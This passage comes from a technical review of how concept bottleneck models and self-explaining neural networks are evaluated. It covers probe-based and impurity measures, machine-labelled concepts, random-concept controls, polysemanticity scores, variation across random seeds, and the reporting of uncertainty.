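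The probes had an average RMSE of 0.676, compared with 0.680 for the best probe on an ordinary network and about 0.53 for the CBMs. An RMSE of 0.676 leaves about 46% of the concept variance unexplained. The difference between the SENN and the ordinary network is far smaller than the variation between training runs, and the SENN result comes from only two random seeds. Koh and colleagues conclude that training directly on the relevant concepts helps if they are known in advance.

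The comparison is somewhat uneven. The SENN was trained to classify grades, while the other models predicted them as numbers. It also used the public code that Hussain and colleagues considered faulty, though they don't describe the bug and it may not have affected this result. On the other hand, the ordinary network's best probe could use a layer with far more than ten values, so the SENN's ten concept values held about as much linearly readable information about the signs as a much larger layer. There is no equivalent result for the birds because the SENN code needed too much memory for CUB.

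A low probe error would show that the concept values together contain the information, but not that any single concept represents a sign. Suppose one learned concept equals spur severity plus joint-space narrowing, and another equals spur severity minus narrowing. A linear probe recovers spur severity perfectly by averaging the two, yet neither concept means "bone spur", and neither concept's relevance shows how much spurs matter to the grade. A high probe error doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a linear probe can miss information stored nonlinearly. Koh and colleagues add that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one concept in the model without changing others, so it is hard to test whether the concept affects the prediction.

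To test individual concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, matched each true concept to a learned one. They trained a small network to predict each true concept from each learned concept, paired the two with the highest AUC, set them aside, and repeated the pairing until every true concept was matched. They then computed the oracle impurity score on TabularToy, dSprites and 3dshapes, with five random seeds.

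The SENN performed the task about as well as the other models, but its individual concepts did not correspond well to the true ones. They were less pure than those of some models trained without any labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that information about each true concept was spread across the SENN's concepts. Because the impurity score also counts missing information, it can't distinguish mixed concepts from poorly learned ones.

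*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) makes a third comparison, measuring the distance between learned concepts and annotated attributes on AwA2 and CUB. SENN had a larger error than the paper's own model, even when that model was trained without concept labels. A SENN's concepts have no fixed order or scale, so this distance is meaningful only if the researcher first aligns the concepts with the attributes. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean the accuracy obtainable from the concepts alone, so its faithfulness scores can't be compared with the correlations described above.

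### Newer measures

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps the original approach, with the same three-term loss and Lipschitz-based idea of stability. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (2024) instead evaluates the concepts themselves, scoring how consistent they are within each class. SENN scored 0.61 to 0.81 on digits but 0.21 to 0.31 on two sets of more varied images. The lower scores are identical to another model's in all eight settings, possibly because of a copying error.

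*ConceptSMILE* (2026) argues that even models designed to be interpretable need independent checks, and that researchers too often measure properties such as faithfulness and robustness separately. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) combine several measures. Their model lets users trace how much each concept contributes to the output and which part of the input it came from. They score the consistency of its concepts using a large pretrained model, and in their user study, people found the concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods. This tests explicitness without relying on the researchers' own reading of a few prototypes.

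## How are concepts scored when people have not labelled them?

Many recent CBMs, like SENNs, learn without human concept labels, so researchers can't compute their concept accuracy in the usual sense. They can instead test the method on a labelled dataset, or look for signs of quality in the concepts themselves.

### Written by a language model or discovered in a network

One approach uses a language model to write the concepts and a vision-language model to score them. LF-CBM, from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), uses a list written by GPT-3 and similarity scores from CLIP. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) replaced the similarity scores with an object detector, Grounding DINO, which draws a box around anything that matches a phrase. They labelled a concept as present if the detector was confident enough in a box, and dropped any concept that the detector never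 found. Dropping these concepts is meant to remove features that no photograph can show, such as "loud music".

The other approach starts from a trained network and looks for patterns in its features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a feature vector $a$ as a longer vector $h$ in which most values are zero, then reconstructs $a$ from it:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

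ReLU sets negative values to 0. The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned by minimising $\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$, so $h$ has to preserve the information in $a$ while using few non-zero values. Each entry of $h$ is a candidate concept. Ideally, one entry is active only for hooked beaks and another only for water.

Like the concepts of a SENN, these entries have no names. DN-CBM, an early model of this kind, names each entry with the phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to the entry's direction in feature space. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) warn that naming by similarity can miss a concept's exact boundaries. They recommend testing each name on edited images, for example to see whether a concept tracks colour or shape, and having a person check the result. Such checks are feasible because their method keeps only a few dozen concepts.

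De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, treat each name as a hypothesis. They show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't, and ask it for a name. GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images for the named concept, and the researchers train their model, M-CBM, on those labels instead of on the SAE's values.

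### How far machine labels differ from expert labels

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine labels with the annotations on three datasets: 3dshapes, CelebA and CUB. The task is to detect a red pill-shaped object in 3dshapes and to predict a celebrity's gender in CelebA. They gave every model the dataset's own concept list, so each machine label had a human counterpart. The table shows the precision and recall of the machine labels, averaged over concepts.

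| Labelling model | 3dshapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA (answers questions about images) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The machine labels were worst on 3dshapes, even though its concepts are as simple as "red wall". Debole and colleagues suspect that the dataset's synthetic images differ too much from the models' training data. They add that larger vision-language models might do better.

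Grounding DINO's result on CUB is better than that of crowdworkers who looked at the same photographs, so it probably doesn't reflect detection alone. By the rough counts given earlier, the crowdworkers' per-image labels would have an average precision of about 0.73 and a recall of about 0.78 against the class-level labels, counting "present" and "absent" equally. The original VLG-CBM method prompts the detector only with concepts already assigned to the image's class. If Debole and colleagues kept that step and scored the boxes against class-level labels, almost every box would count as correct.

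They then trained five models on each dataset, with five random seeds each. The table shows three of them. The standard CBM learned from the human annotations, LF-CBM from CLIP and VLG-CBM from Grounding DINO. Disentanglement is 1 if each predicted concept helps predict only one true concept, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Leakage also runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Data | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Disentanglement | Leakage |
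|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes | CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 3dshapes | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3dshapes | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| CUB | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
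| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Many of the concept AUCs are well below 0.5. If these were true ROC-AUCs, the models would tend to rank images without a concept above images with it, so it is safer to read the values as relative scores. Even as relative scores, they show that LF-CBM's concepts were far worse than the standard CBM's, although the two models predicted bird species about equally well. Debole and colleagues built both models on a network already trained to identify the species. LaBo, another CLIP-based model, had no such network and reached an F1 of only 0.27.

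Debole and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. Their results support this for leakage but not for their other two measures of quality. Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with the oracle impurity score, for which lower is better. The 75 models come from only 15 combinations of design and dataset, so these correlations rest on less evidence than 75 independent models would provide.

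Low leakage on CUB is also weak evidence of good concepts. The true class-level concepts identify every species, so even a model with almost meaningless concepts can have a leakage score close to 0.

### Why irrelevant concepts can support the right answer

Suppose a network computes two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the class depends only on $z_1$. Define two arbitrary concepts, $c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $c_2 = 3z_1 - z_2$. Neither means anything, but $(c_1 + 2c_2)/7 = z_1$, so a linear label predictor can recover $z_1$ exactly.

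Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. Let the network have $d$ features, and let an untrained layer with random weights turn them into $k$ concept scores. A linear classifier with weights $w$ on the original features can then be imitated by one on the concept scores, with an expected squared error of at most

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert_2^2 & k < d \\[4pt] 0 & k \ge d \end{cases}$$

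Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. Language models often write concept lists that long. The LF-CBM list for ImageNet has 4,523 concepts, while ResNet-50, a network often used for this task, has 2,048 features.

This helps to explain why Tapli and colleagues' CBMs could classify photographs accurately with random strings as concepts. Accuracy can also stay almost the same when the concepts change. When GPT-3 wrote a new list of ImageNet concepts for LF-CBM, accuracy was 71.89%, compared with 71.95% with the old list. The concepts and weights behind individual predictions, however, could differ considerably. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that general, ready-made vocabularies beat lists written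 by a language model by 2.3 to 2.9 points with four networks. Those gains don't show that the ready-made concepts describe the images better.

A random-concept control measures how accurate a model can be without meaningful concepts. Srivastava and colleagues use an untrained concept layer, which shows what the label predictor can recover from the network's features. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses random phrases generated without reference to the dataset. De Santis and colleagues put random words through the whole labelling process, so their control also detects class information that the labelling adds.

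### Limiting how many concepts a prediction can use

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC). This is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class:

$$\text{NEC}(W_F) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big\{(W_F)_{ij} \neq 0\big\}$$

$W_F$ holds the label predictor's weights for $C$ classes and $k$ concepts. To reach a chosen limit, they train the label predictor with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, relax the penalty until the count is close to the limit, and prune the smallest remaining weights. They recommend a limit of five, which is few enough for a person to inspect easily.

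Training with the limit is different from displaying only the top five concepts of an unrestricted model. On CUB, removing all but the five largest weights per class changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. It changed only 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which was trained with a limit of five.

The table shows accuracy at a limit of five. The first three columns use CLIP's image network. The last two use networks trained on ImageNet and on bird species.

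| Concept layer | CIFAR-100, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | ImageNet, own network | CUB, own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 41.5% | 68.9% |
| LF-CBM | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 73.2% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's network, the limit separates the random layer from most trained ones. The limit is much less effective when the network has already learned to identify the birds. In the last column, the random layer scores 15 points higher than LF-CBM and comes within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The random layer has 512 units, so the label predictor can choose the five that happen to suit each species best.

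A further problem with VLG-CBM's lead is that the model still came close to black-box accuracy on CUB, with only one or two concepts per prediction, when De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts with random words. This happens because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes before labelling and looks for it only in images of those classes. If a random word can be marked as present only in photographs of crows, learning to predict it is nearly the same as learning to recognise crows.

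When the researchers instead labelled every concept across all images, accuracy fell sharply, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words at strict limits. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) used the original VLG-CBM procedure to test concepts extracted from image captions. Replacing VLG-CBM's list with these concepts raised CUB accuracy from 75.8% to 76.3% at a limit of five. If random words do about as well in the same procedure, that gain is weak evidence of either list's quality.

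De Santis and colleagues also modify the limit itself. With three classes, an NEC of five allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, which may be too few if a class looks different in different settings. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) counts the concepts that matter for each image and class. With $u_k$ as the absolute value of concept $k$'s score times its weight, and $u_{(s)}$ as the $s$-th largest of these contributions, the count is

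$$\min\Big\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \ge \tau \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k\Big\}$$

The NCC is the average of this count. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3, the largest three make up 97% of the total, so the count is three at $\tau = 0.95$.

At an NCC of five on CUB, species accuracy was 73.7% for M-CBM, 69.1% for a VLG-CBM modified to label concepts across all images, and 58.1% for LF-CBM, compared with 76.7% for the black box. M-CBM beat its random-word control at NCCs of three to five, but their accuracy was similar from about ten upwards. Limiting NCC does not by itself ensure accurate concept predictions. The modified VLG-CBM's concept predictions had an average ROC-AUC of only 62% against the machine labels it was trained to match, yet it got more than two thirds of the species right.

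### Scoring the concepts directly

Some scores use only the text of a concept list. Cagliyan and colleagues compare each class's concept phrases with the class name in CLIP's text space and call the similarity "purity". Alshami and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated measure. Cagliyan and colleagues also measure separation, which is how far apart the classes' phrases are, and ask GPT-3.5 whether each phrase suits its class. Their own list and VLG-CBM's tied on purity (0.52), while HybridCBM, a model with partly learned concepts, had the best separation (0.80) but the worst GPT-3.5 rating (0.46). None of these scores measures whether a model detects the concepts in images, and a phrase that only paraphrased the class name would score well on purity.

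Alshami and colleagues instead score the concepts a model has learned. They tested five models trained without concept labels. DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM (Concept Foundation Model) use SAEs. D-CBM groups similar image segments into concepts, and SALF-CBM uses CLIP to score concepts in different parts of the image.

Their label-free version of semantic coherence works as described earlier, but compares the regions a concept highlights in images where the concept is active instead of images where annotators marked it. Coherence was low for all five models, particularly on the two datasets with small object parts. MSAE had the highest average, but its concepts ranged from completely incoherent to highly coherent.

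Insertion and deletion curves show how many concepts a model's answers depend on. The utility of concept $k$ is the average change in the true class's score $s(x)$ when the concept is set to zero:

$$u(k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|s(x) - s^{(-k)}(x)\big|\Big]$$

For the deletion curve, the researchers remove concepts in order of utility and track task accuracy. For the insertion curve, they start with all concepts at zero and restore them in the same order. Most models lost nearly all their accuracy after a few deletions, while CFM's accuracy declined more gradually on CUB and PartImageNet.

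Alshami and colleagues take a sharp drop as a sign that a few concepts capture most of the evidence. Having only a few concepts to check can make an answer easier to inspect, but those concepts may still be meaningless. A model with random words as concepts and only five weights per class would also show a sharp drop.

Dictionary disentanglement applies only to SAEs. It measures how far the directions that the SAE uses to reconstruct features, scaled to length 1, point away from one another:

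$$\text{DI}(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max\big(0,\, \hat{d}_i^\top \hat{d}_j\big)$$

All three SAE-based models scored highly, with CFM and MSAE close to 1, but this score also needs a random baseline. DN-CBM has 6,144 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. Their average positive similarity is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi \times 768} = 0.014$, so a random dictionary would score about 0.986. Duplicates barely affect the result either. If two of the 6,144 directions were identical, the score of each would fall by less than 0.0002. Alshami and colleagues describe the measure as a check for redundancy, not for meaning.

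### Two polysemanticity scores that disagree

A concept is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as beaks and car mirrors. Alshami and colleagues measure this in two ways, both based on the 15 images that activate a concept most strongly.

Concept polysemantic entropy (CPE), which they take from earlier work, relies on language. A vision-language model describes the highlighted region of each image in short phrases, and the researchers merge phrases with the same meaning. If $q_a$ is the share of descriptions that use phrase $a$, and there are $m$ distinct phrases, then

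$$\text{CPE} = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{a} q_a \log q_a$$

A higher value means more varied descriptions. Dividing by $\log m$ makes the score depend more on how evenly the phrases occur than on how many distinct phrases there are. Apart from a correction for concepts with few distinct phrases, five phrases used three times each would score 1, the same as 15 different phrases used once each.

The visual polysemanticity score (VPS) skips the descriptions. It represents each highlighted region by its DINOv2 features, sorts the 15 regions into between two and six clusters, and keeps the clustering with the best silhouette score. The silhouette score is high when regions are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. A concept counts as polysemantic if its best score $s_c^\star$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and a model's VPS is the share of such concepts:

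$$\text{VPS}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{1}\big[s_c^\star \ge \tau\big]$$

CPE ranks CFM and MSAE among the most polysemantic of the five models, but VPS ranks them as the least polysemantic on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues favour VPS, partly because it agrees with user studies by the models' developers. Several members of Alshami's team helped to build CFM, DN-CBM or D-CBM, so independent evidence would be stronger.

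Alshami and colleagues also ran a study in which 45 people judged 60 concepts from highlighted image regions. People's judgements had a rank correlation of 0.51 with VPS and 0.18 with CPE. This favours VPS, but they note that they did not show the difference to be statistically significant. The published p-values (0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE) also don't fit a sample of 60 concepts. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.18 would have a p-value of about 0.18.

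The choice of visual features seems to matter less. With two other feature extractors, CFM and MSAE still had the lowest VPS at low thresholds, although some rankings changed at higher thresholds.

VPS is also misleading when the 15 regions have nothing in common, because they form no clear clusters and the concept counts as having one meaning. The results on COCO suggest that semantic coherence can detect such cases.

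| Model | VPS at $\tau = 0.10$ (lower is better) | Semantic coherence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33% | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | 38% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 62% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65% | 0.160 |

D-CBM and MSAE have almost the same VPS, but the regions that MSAE's concepts highlight are much more alike.

CPE and VPS differ partly because they use different criteria for what counts as one meaning. A concept that responds to car wheels and bicycle wheels may form two visual clusters, while a language model would label both "wheel". The language-based grouping is more relevant to a user who reads concept names, while the visual clusters are more informative for a researcher checking whether a concept detects one visual pattern.

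A larger human study could help decide between the scores, especially if it focused on concepts they rate differently. Another test would use concepts whose meaning is known in advance. A researcher could combine a reliable beak detector and a reliable wheel detector into a single concept, do the same for other pairs, and check which score separates the combined concepts from the originals. Adding concepts that respond to random images would show whether either score gives meaningless concepts the same rating as concepts with a single meaning.

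## How much do results change with the random seed, and how should that be reported?

Training the same CBM twice on the same photographs with different random seeds produces two models with different weights and usually slightly different accuracies. A better score is evidence of a better design only if the gain is large compared with this variation between runs.

The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training images, and other random steps, such as flipping and cropping images or dropout (switching off randomly chosen units during training). In a CEM, it also determines which concepts the training procedure replaces with their true values. Many concept encoders start from a network already trained on ImageNet, and in those encoders the seed sets the starting weights of only the newly added layers.

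Some of these sources of randomness affect results more than others. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 ordinary networks on tabular data and small images. In each pool they varied only the starting weights, the data order or the dropout. Changing the starting weights often produced a wider range of accuracies and more disagreement about individual inputs than changing either of the others. This may not hold for CBMs with pretrained encoders.

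### What "plus or minus" means

Suppose three runs of a CBM identify 70%, 73% and 76% of species correctly. With $a_i$ as the accuracy of run $i$ and $\bar{a}$ as the mean of $n$ runs, the standard deviation (SD) is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

Here it is 3 points. It describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean, which matters to someone who will train one model and use it. The standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, describes how far the mean of $n$ runs typically falls from the mean of a very large number of runs. Here it is 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is a range around the mean:

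$$\bar{a} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If many researchers repeated the experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the long-run mean. The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and is large for small $n$ because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the SD. For the three runs above, the interval is 73% ± 7.5 points.

| Runs | $t_{n-1}$ | Half-width of the 95% interval | Plausible range for the true SD |
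|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 $s$ | 0.5 $s$ to 6.3 $s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 $s$ | 0.6 $s$ to 2.9 $s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 $s$ | 0.7 $s$ to 1.8 $s$ |

The last column is also a 95% interval. A very small SD from three runs may therefore be due to chance. Both intervals assume that results follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to confirm that.

Papers on CBMs put different quantities after the "±" sign. Koh and colleagues give two SDs, so the error of 19.9% ± 0.6 for their joint bird model corresponds to an SD of 0.3 points. Saralajew and colleagues give one SD over three seeds. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes its uncertainties as "2 sample mean σ across 5 runs", which most naturally means two standard errors. The table shows the "±" value under each convention for the same five runs with an SD of 1 point.

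| Convention | Printed value |
|---|---|
| Two SDs (Koh and colleagues) | ± 2.0 |
| One SD (Saralajew and colleagues) | ± 1.0 |
| Two standard errors (De Felice and colleagues) | ± 0.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | ± 1.2 |

Misreading what ± means can change the inferred SD by more than a factor of two. De Felice and colleagues report 56.8% ± 4.2 for a linear CBM on a bird dataset. If the 4.2 is two standard errors, the SD is 4.7 points, but if it is two SDs, the SD is 2.1 points. Some software also divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ by default, which makes the SD of three runs 18% smaller.

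### Two comparisons worked through

To compare two designs, a researcher needs an interval for the difference between their means. With $n$ runs of each, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n} + \frac{s_B^2}{n}}$$

With per-image labels on CUB, the CEM of Saralajew and colleagues had a task accuracy of 67.5% (SD 2.5) and their CBM 58.2% (SD 2.7). The difference is 9.3 points and the standard error is

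$$\sqrt{\frac{2.48^2 + 2.67^2}{3}} = 2.1$$

Welch's method, which allows for unequal spreads, gives a multiplier of about 2.8, so the interval is $9.3 \pm 5.8$, or about 3.5 to 15.2 points. The CEM is very probably more accurate, but three runs are too few to tell whether its advantage is small or large.

For concept accuracy, the CEM scored 79.8% (SD 0.4) and the CBM 80.2% (SD 0.1). The difference, CEM minus CBM, is −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.26. Because nearly all the variation comes from one model, the multiplier on the standard error rises to about 3.7, giving an interval from −1.4 to 0.6 points. These runs show no detectable difference, but they don't prove that the two models are equal.

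The same concept predictions do differ in ROC-AUC, which was 66.6% (SD 0.2) for the CEM and 64.0% (SD 0.5) for the CBM. The interval for the difference is about 1.6 to 3.6 points in the CEM's favour. Whether two models appear to differ can therefore depend on the metric as well as the number of runs.

The same calculation makes an earlier result about leakage less certain. When Saralajew and colleagues added a label loss to their small-patch model, the share of species that a probe could identify from the model's scores rose from 43% to 55%. The SD with the label loss was 4.3 points, so the interval for the 12-point gain runs from about 1.5 to 23 points. The drop in concept accuracy, from 90% to 71%, is more certain, with an interval of about 12 to 27 points.

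### Unequal spread

Designs can differ far more in their spread across seeds than in their average results. Koh and colleagues' independent knee model had a grade error only slightly larger than the sequential model's (0.435 against 0.418), but its SD was six times as large. The spread also depends on the type of label. The SDs of 2.5 and 2.7 points above come from per-image labels, while the same two designs had SDs of less than 0.2 points with class-level labels.

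Alshami and colleagues report an extreme case of seed variation on SUB, the test with one swapped attribute per bird. They measured how often each model detected the new attribute, averaged over three seeds. The spread, presumably an SD, was between 1 and 2 points for five of the six CBMs. For MCBM it was 18 points, with a mean of 33%.

Very different sets of results fit those two numbers, such as 15%, 33% and 51%, or 22%, 22% and 54%, or 12%, 43% and 43%. In the first two cases, one run would be above the 50% chance level, although the mean is well below it. The formula for a 95% interval gives 33% ± 45 points, which includes impossible negative values. Reporting the three individual results would be more useful than any summary.

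Alshami and colleagues report an unusually low mean concept accuracy for MCBM on CUB (72%) but give no spread across the three runs. All three may have been poor, or one may have failed badly.

### Variation that the seed doesn't cover

Even a perfectly repeatable model would get a slightly different score on a new set of test photographs. For an accuracy $p$ on $N$ images, the standard error from this source is

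$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{5{,}794}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

for a model that identifies 75% of the birds in the CUB test set. Training more runs doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same photographs. It is smaller when two models share a test set, since both tend to fail on the same difficult images. If exactly one of the two is right on a share $q$ of the images, the standard error of their difference is roughly $\sqrt{q/N}$. With $q$ at 10%, that is 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 if each model had its own test set.

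Standard errors for concept accuracy need more care because concept errors cluster within images. The CUB test set has about 650,000 image-concept pairs, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 0.02 points, which is too low because the effective sample is much smaller. In the knee x-ray data, several x-rays can come from one patient, so a researcher should estimate the standard error by resampling whole patients, not single x-rays. Recall on rare concepts also has a large standard error. If a concept is present in 5% of the CUB test images, its recall is computed from about 290 images, and at a recall of 80% the standard error is 2.3 points.

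Results also vary with how the data is split into training, validation and test sets. Most CUB studies use one standard split, so their spread across seeds doesn't show how results would change with different training images.

Tuning also makes results vary. De Felice and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each model and dataset, while Espinosa Zarlenga mostly reused settings from earlier work. If a researcher tunes once and then trains with five seeds, the spread across those seeds doesn't show how much repeating the tuning would change the result. A design can also look better than its rivals only because it received more tuning.

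Finally, some metrics are random themselves. The impurity scores, for example, require new networks for every calculation, and intervention curves often use a random order of concepts. Repeating the metric on one trained model separates this noise from the seed. With $n$ runs and $R$ repeats of the metric per run, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{metric}}}{R}\right)$$

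Suppose the seed contributes an SD of 1 point, and repeated measurements of the same trained model vary with an SD of 2 points. Five runs with one measurement each give a mean with a standard error of 1 point. Taking four measurements per run reduces it to 0.6 points without any further training.

### Do equally accurate runs rely on the same concepts?

Two runs that each classify 75% of the bird photographs correctly may predict the same species for every photograph or differ on as many as half of them. Even when their predictions match, the runs may rely on different concepts.

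Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied such models. A Rashomon set contains all the models that perform nearly as well as a reference model $(f_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{ref}})$:

$$L(f, g) \leq L(f_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the species error plus the average concept error on validation data, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. A model 1.5 points worse on both errors would qualify, and so would one 3 points worse on species error alone.

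They trained ten CBMs on CUB with different seeds and used SHAP to rank the concepts by their influence on each model's predictions. The top tens of the qualifying models contained 51 different concepts, compared with ten if all the models had agreed. At least six models must have qualified, since five top tens could contain at most 50 concepts. The dataset has 312 attributes, so top tens chosen at random would contain about 87 different concepts for ten models and 55 for six. The level of agreement implied by 51 therefore depends on how many models qualified.

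Espinosa Zarlenga compared two CBMs trained independently with different seeds and found much closer agreement. Of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared an average of 4.45. Two random sets of five from the experiment's 22 concepts would share 1.1 on average.

The two results differ partly because they count different things. A count of distinct concepts grows with the number of models. If ten models had five of their top ten concepts in common and each had five others of its own, the total would be 55, even though any two models would share half their top ten. Feng and colleagues also ranked concepts over the whole dataset, while Espinosa Zarlenga ranked them for each species.

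The number of concepts also affects how much the top-ten lists from different runs overlap. Many of CUB's 312 attributes are near-duplicates, such as a brown breast and a brown belly, so one run may rely on the first and another on the second with little difference in meaning. With 22 concepts, there are fewer substitutes. On CelebA, Feng and colleagues used only six concepts, so every top ten contained all six and the count of shared concepts couldn't show any disagreement.

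The training scheme probably explains much of the rest. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values, which are the same in every run. For a linear label predictor, the usual loss has no separate local minima, so different starting weights lead towards the same solution. Two such label predictors would have similar weights even if their encoders made quite different errors. Feng and colleagues instead trained the encoder and label predictor jointly, so each label predictor adapted to its own encoder. Varying the training scheme and the number of concepts separately, with the same measure of overlap throughout, could show how much each contributes.

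Models that reason differently can also respond differently when someone changes their concept predictions. Feng and colleagues also trained ten models with a penalty for making similar concept predictions. They then reversed five concept predictions at a time on photographs of tigers. For the same five concepts, some models lost no accuracy and others lost up to 99.5%. The penalty encouraged the models to differ, so ordinary runs with different seeds probably vary less.

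### Swapping encoders and label predictors between runs

If two runs have learned the same concepts, the label predictor from one should work with the encoder from the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this into a test. They combine encoder $g_b$ with label predictor $f_a$ and measure how much accuracy the swap costs:

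$$h_{b \to a}(x) = f_a\big(g_b(x)\big), \qquad \Delta_{b \to a} = \text{Acc}(h_{a \to a}) - \text{Acc}(h_{b \to a})$$

Suppose one encoder gives high scores to knees with bone spurs, and another, trained with a very weak concept loss, gives them low scores. Each label predictor has adapted to its own encoder, so both models grade knees correctly. Swapping the encoders gives each label predictor scores with the opposite meaning, so it gets the grades wrong.

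On CUB, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five joint CBMs with class-level labels, which gives 20 mismatched pairs. Swapping in another run's encoder lowered species accuracy by an average of only 0.49 points. Averaging over all the pairs matters because a single swap can raise accuracy if the new encoder is better. However, the 20 results come from only five runs, so they provide less evidence than 20 separate experiments would.

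They also tested synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, with ten concepts such as colour and size. As they reduced the weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss from 1 to 0.01, the models still performed the task almost perfectly, but both accuracy after swapping and the match between predicted and true concepts fell to chance.

A large drop in accuracy after swapping shows that the two halves of a model depend on a code that other runs don't share. A small drop is weaker evidence that the concepts are good. With CUB's class-level labels, two encoders could both recognise the species and predict its usual concepts without detecting wings or beaks, and swapping them would barely change accuracy. Runs that share an architecture, pretrained weights and training data can also learn the same shortcut. The test is even less informative for independently trained CBMs, because their label predictors are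 already nearly identical.

To reduce private codes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one encoder with five label predictors at once and penalised reliance on poorly detected concepts. This roughly doubled accuracy after swapping when concept supervision was weak. On CUB, where swapping already reduced accuracy only slightly, it lowered accuracy after swapping by 0.64 points.

They also propose a measure of disagreement between encoders about a single concept in a single image. If $p_m$ is the probability from run $m$, $\bar{p}$ is the mean over $M$ runs and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, the disagreement is

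$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

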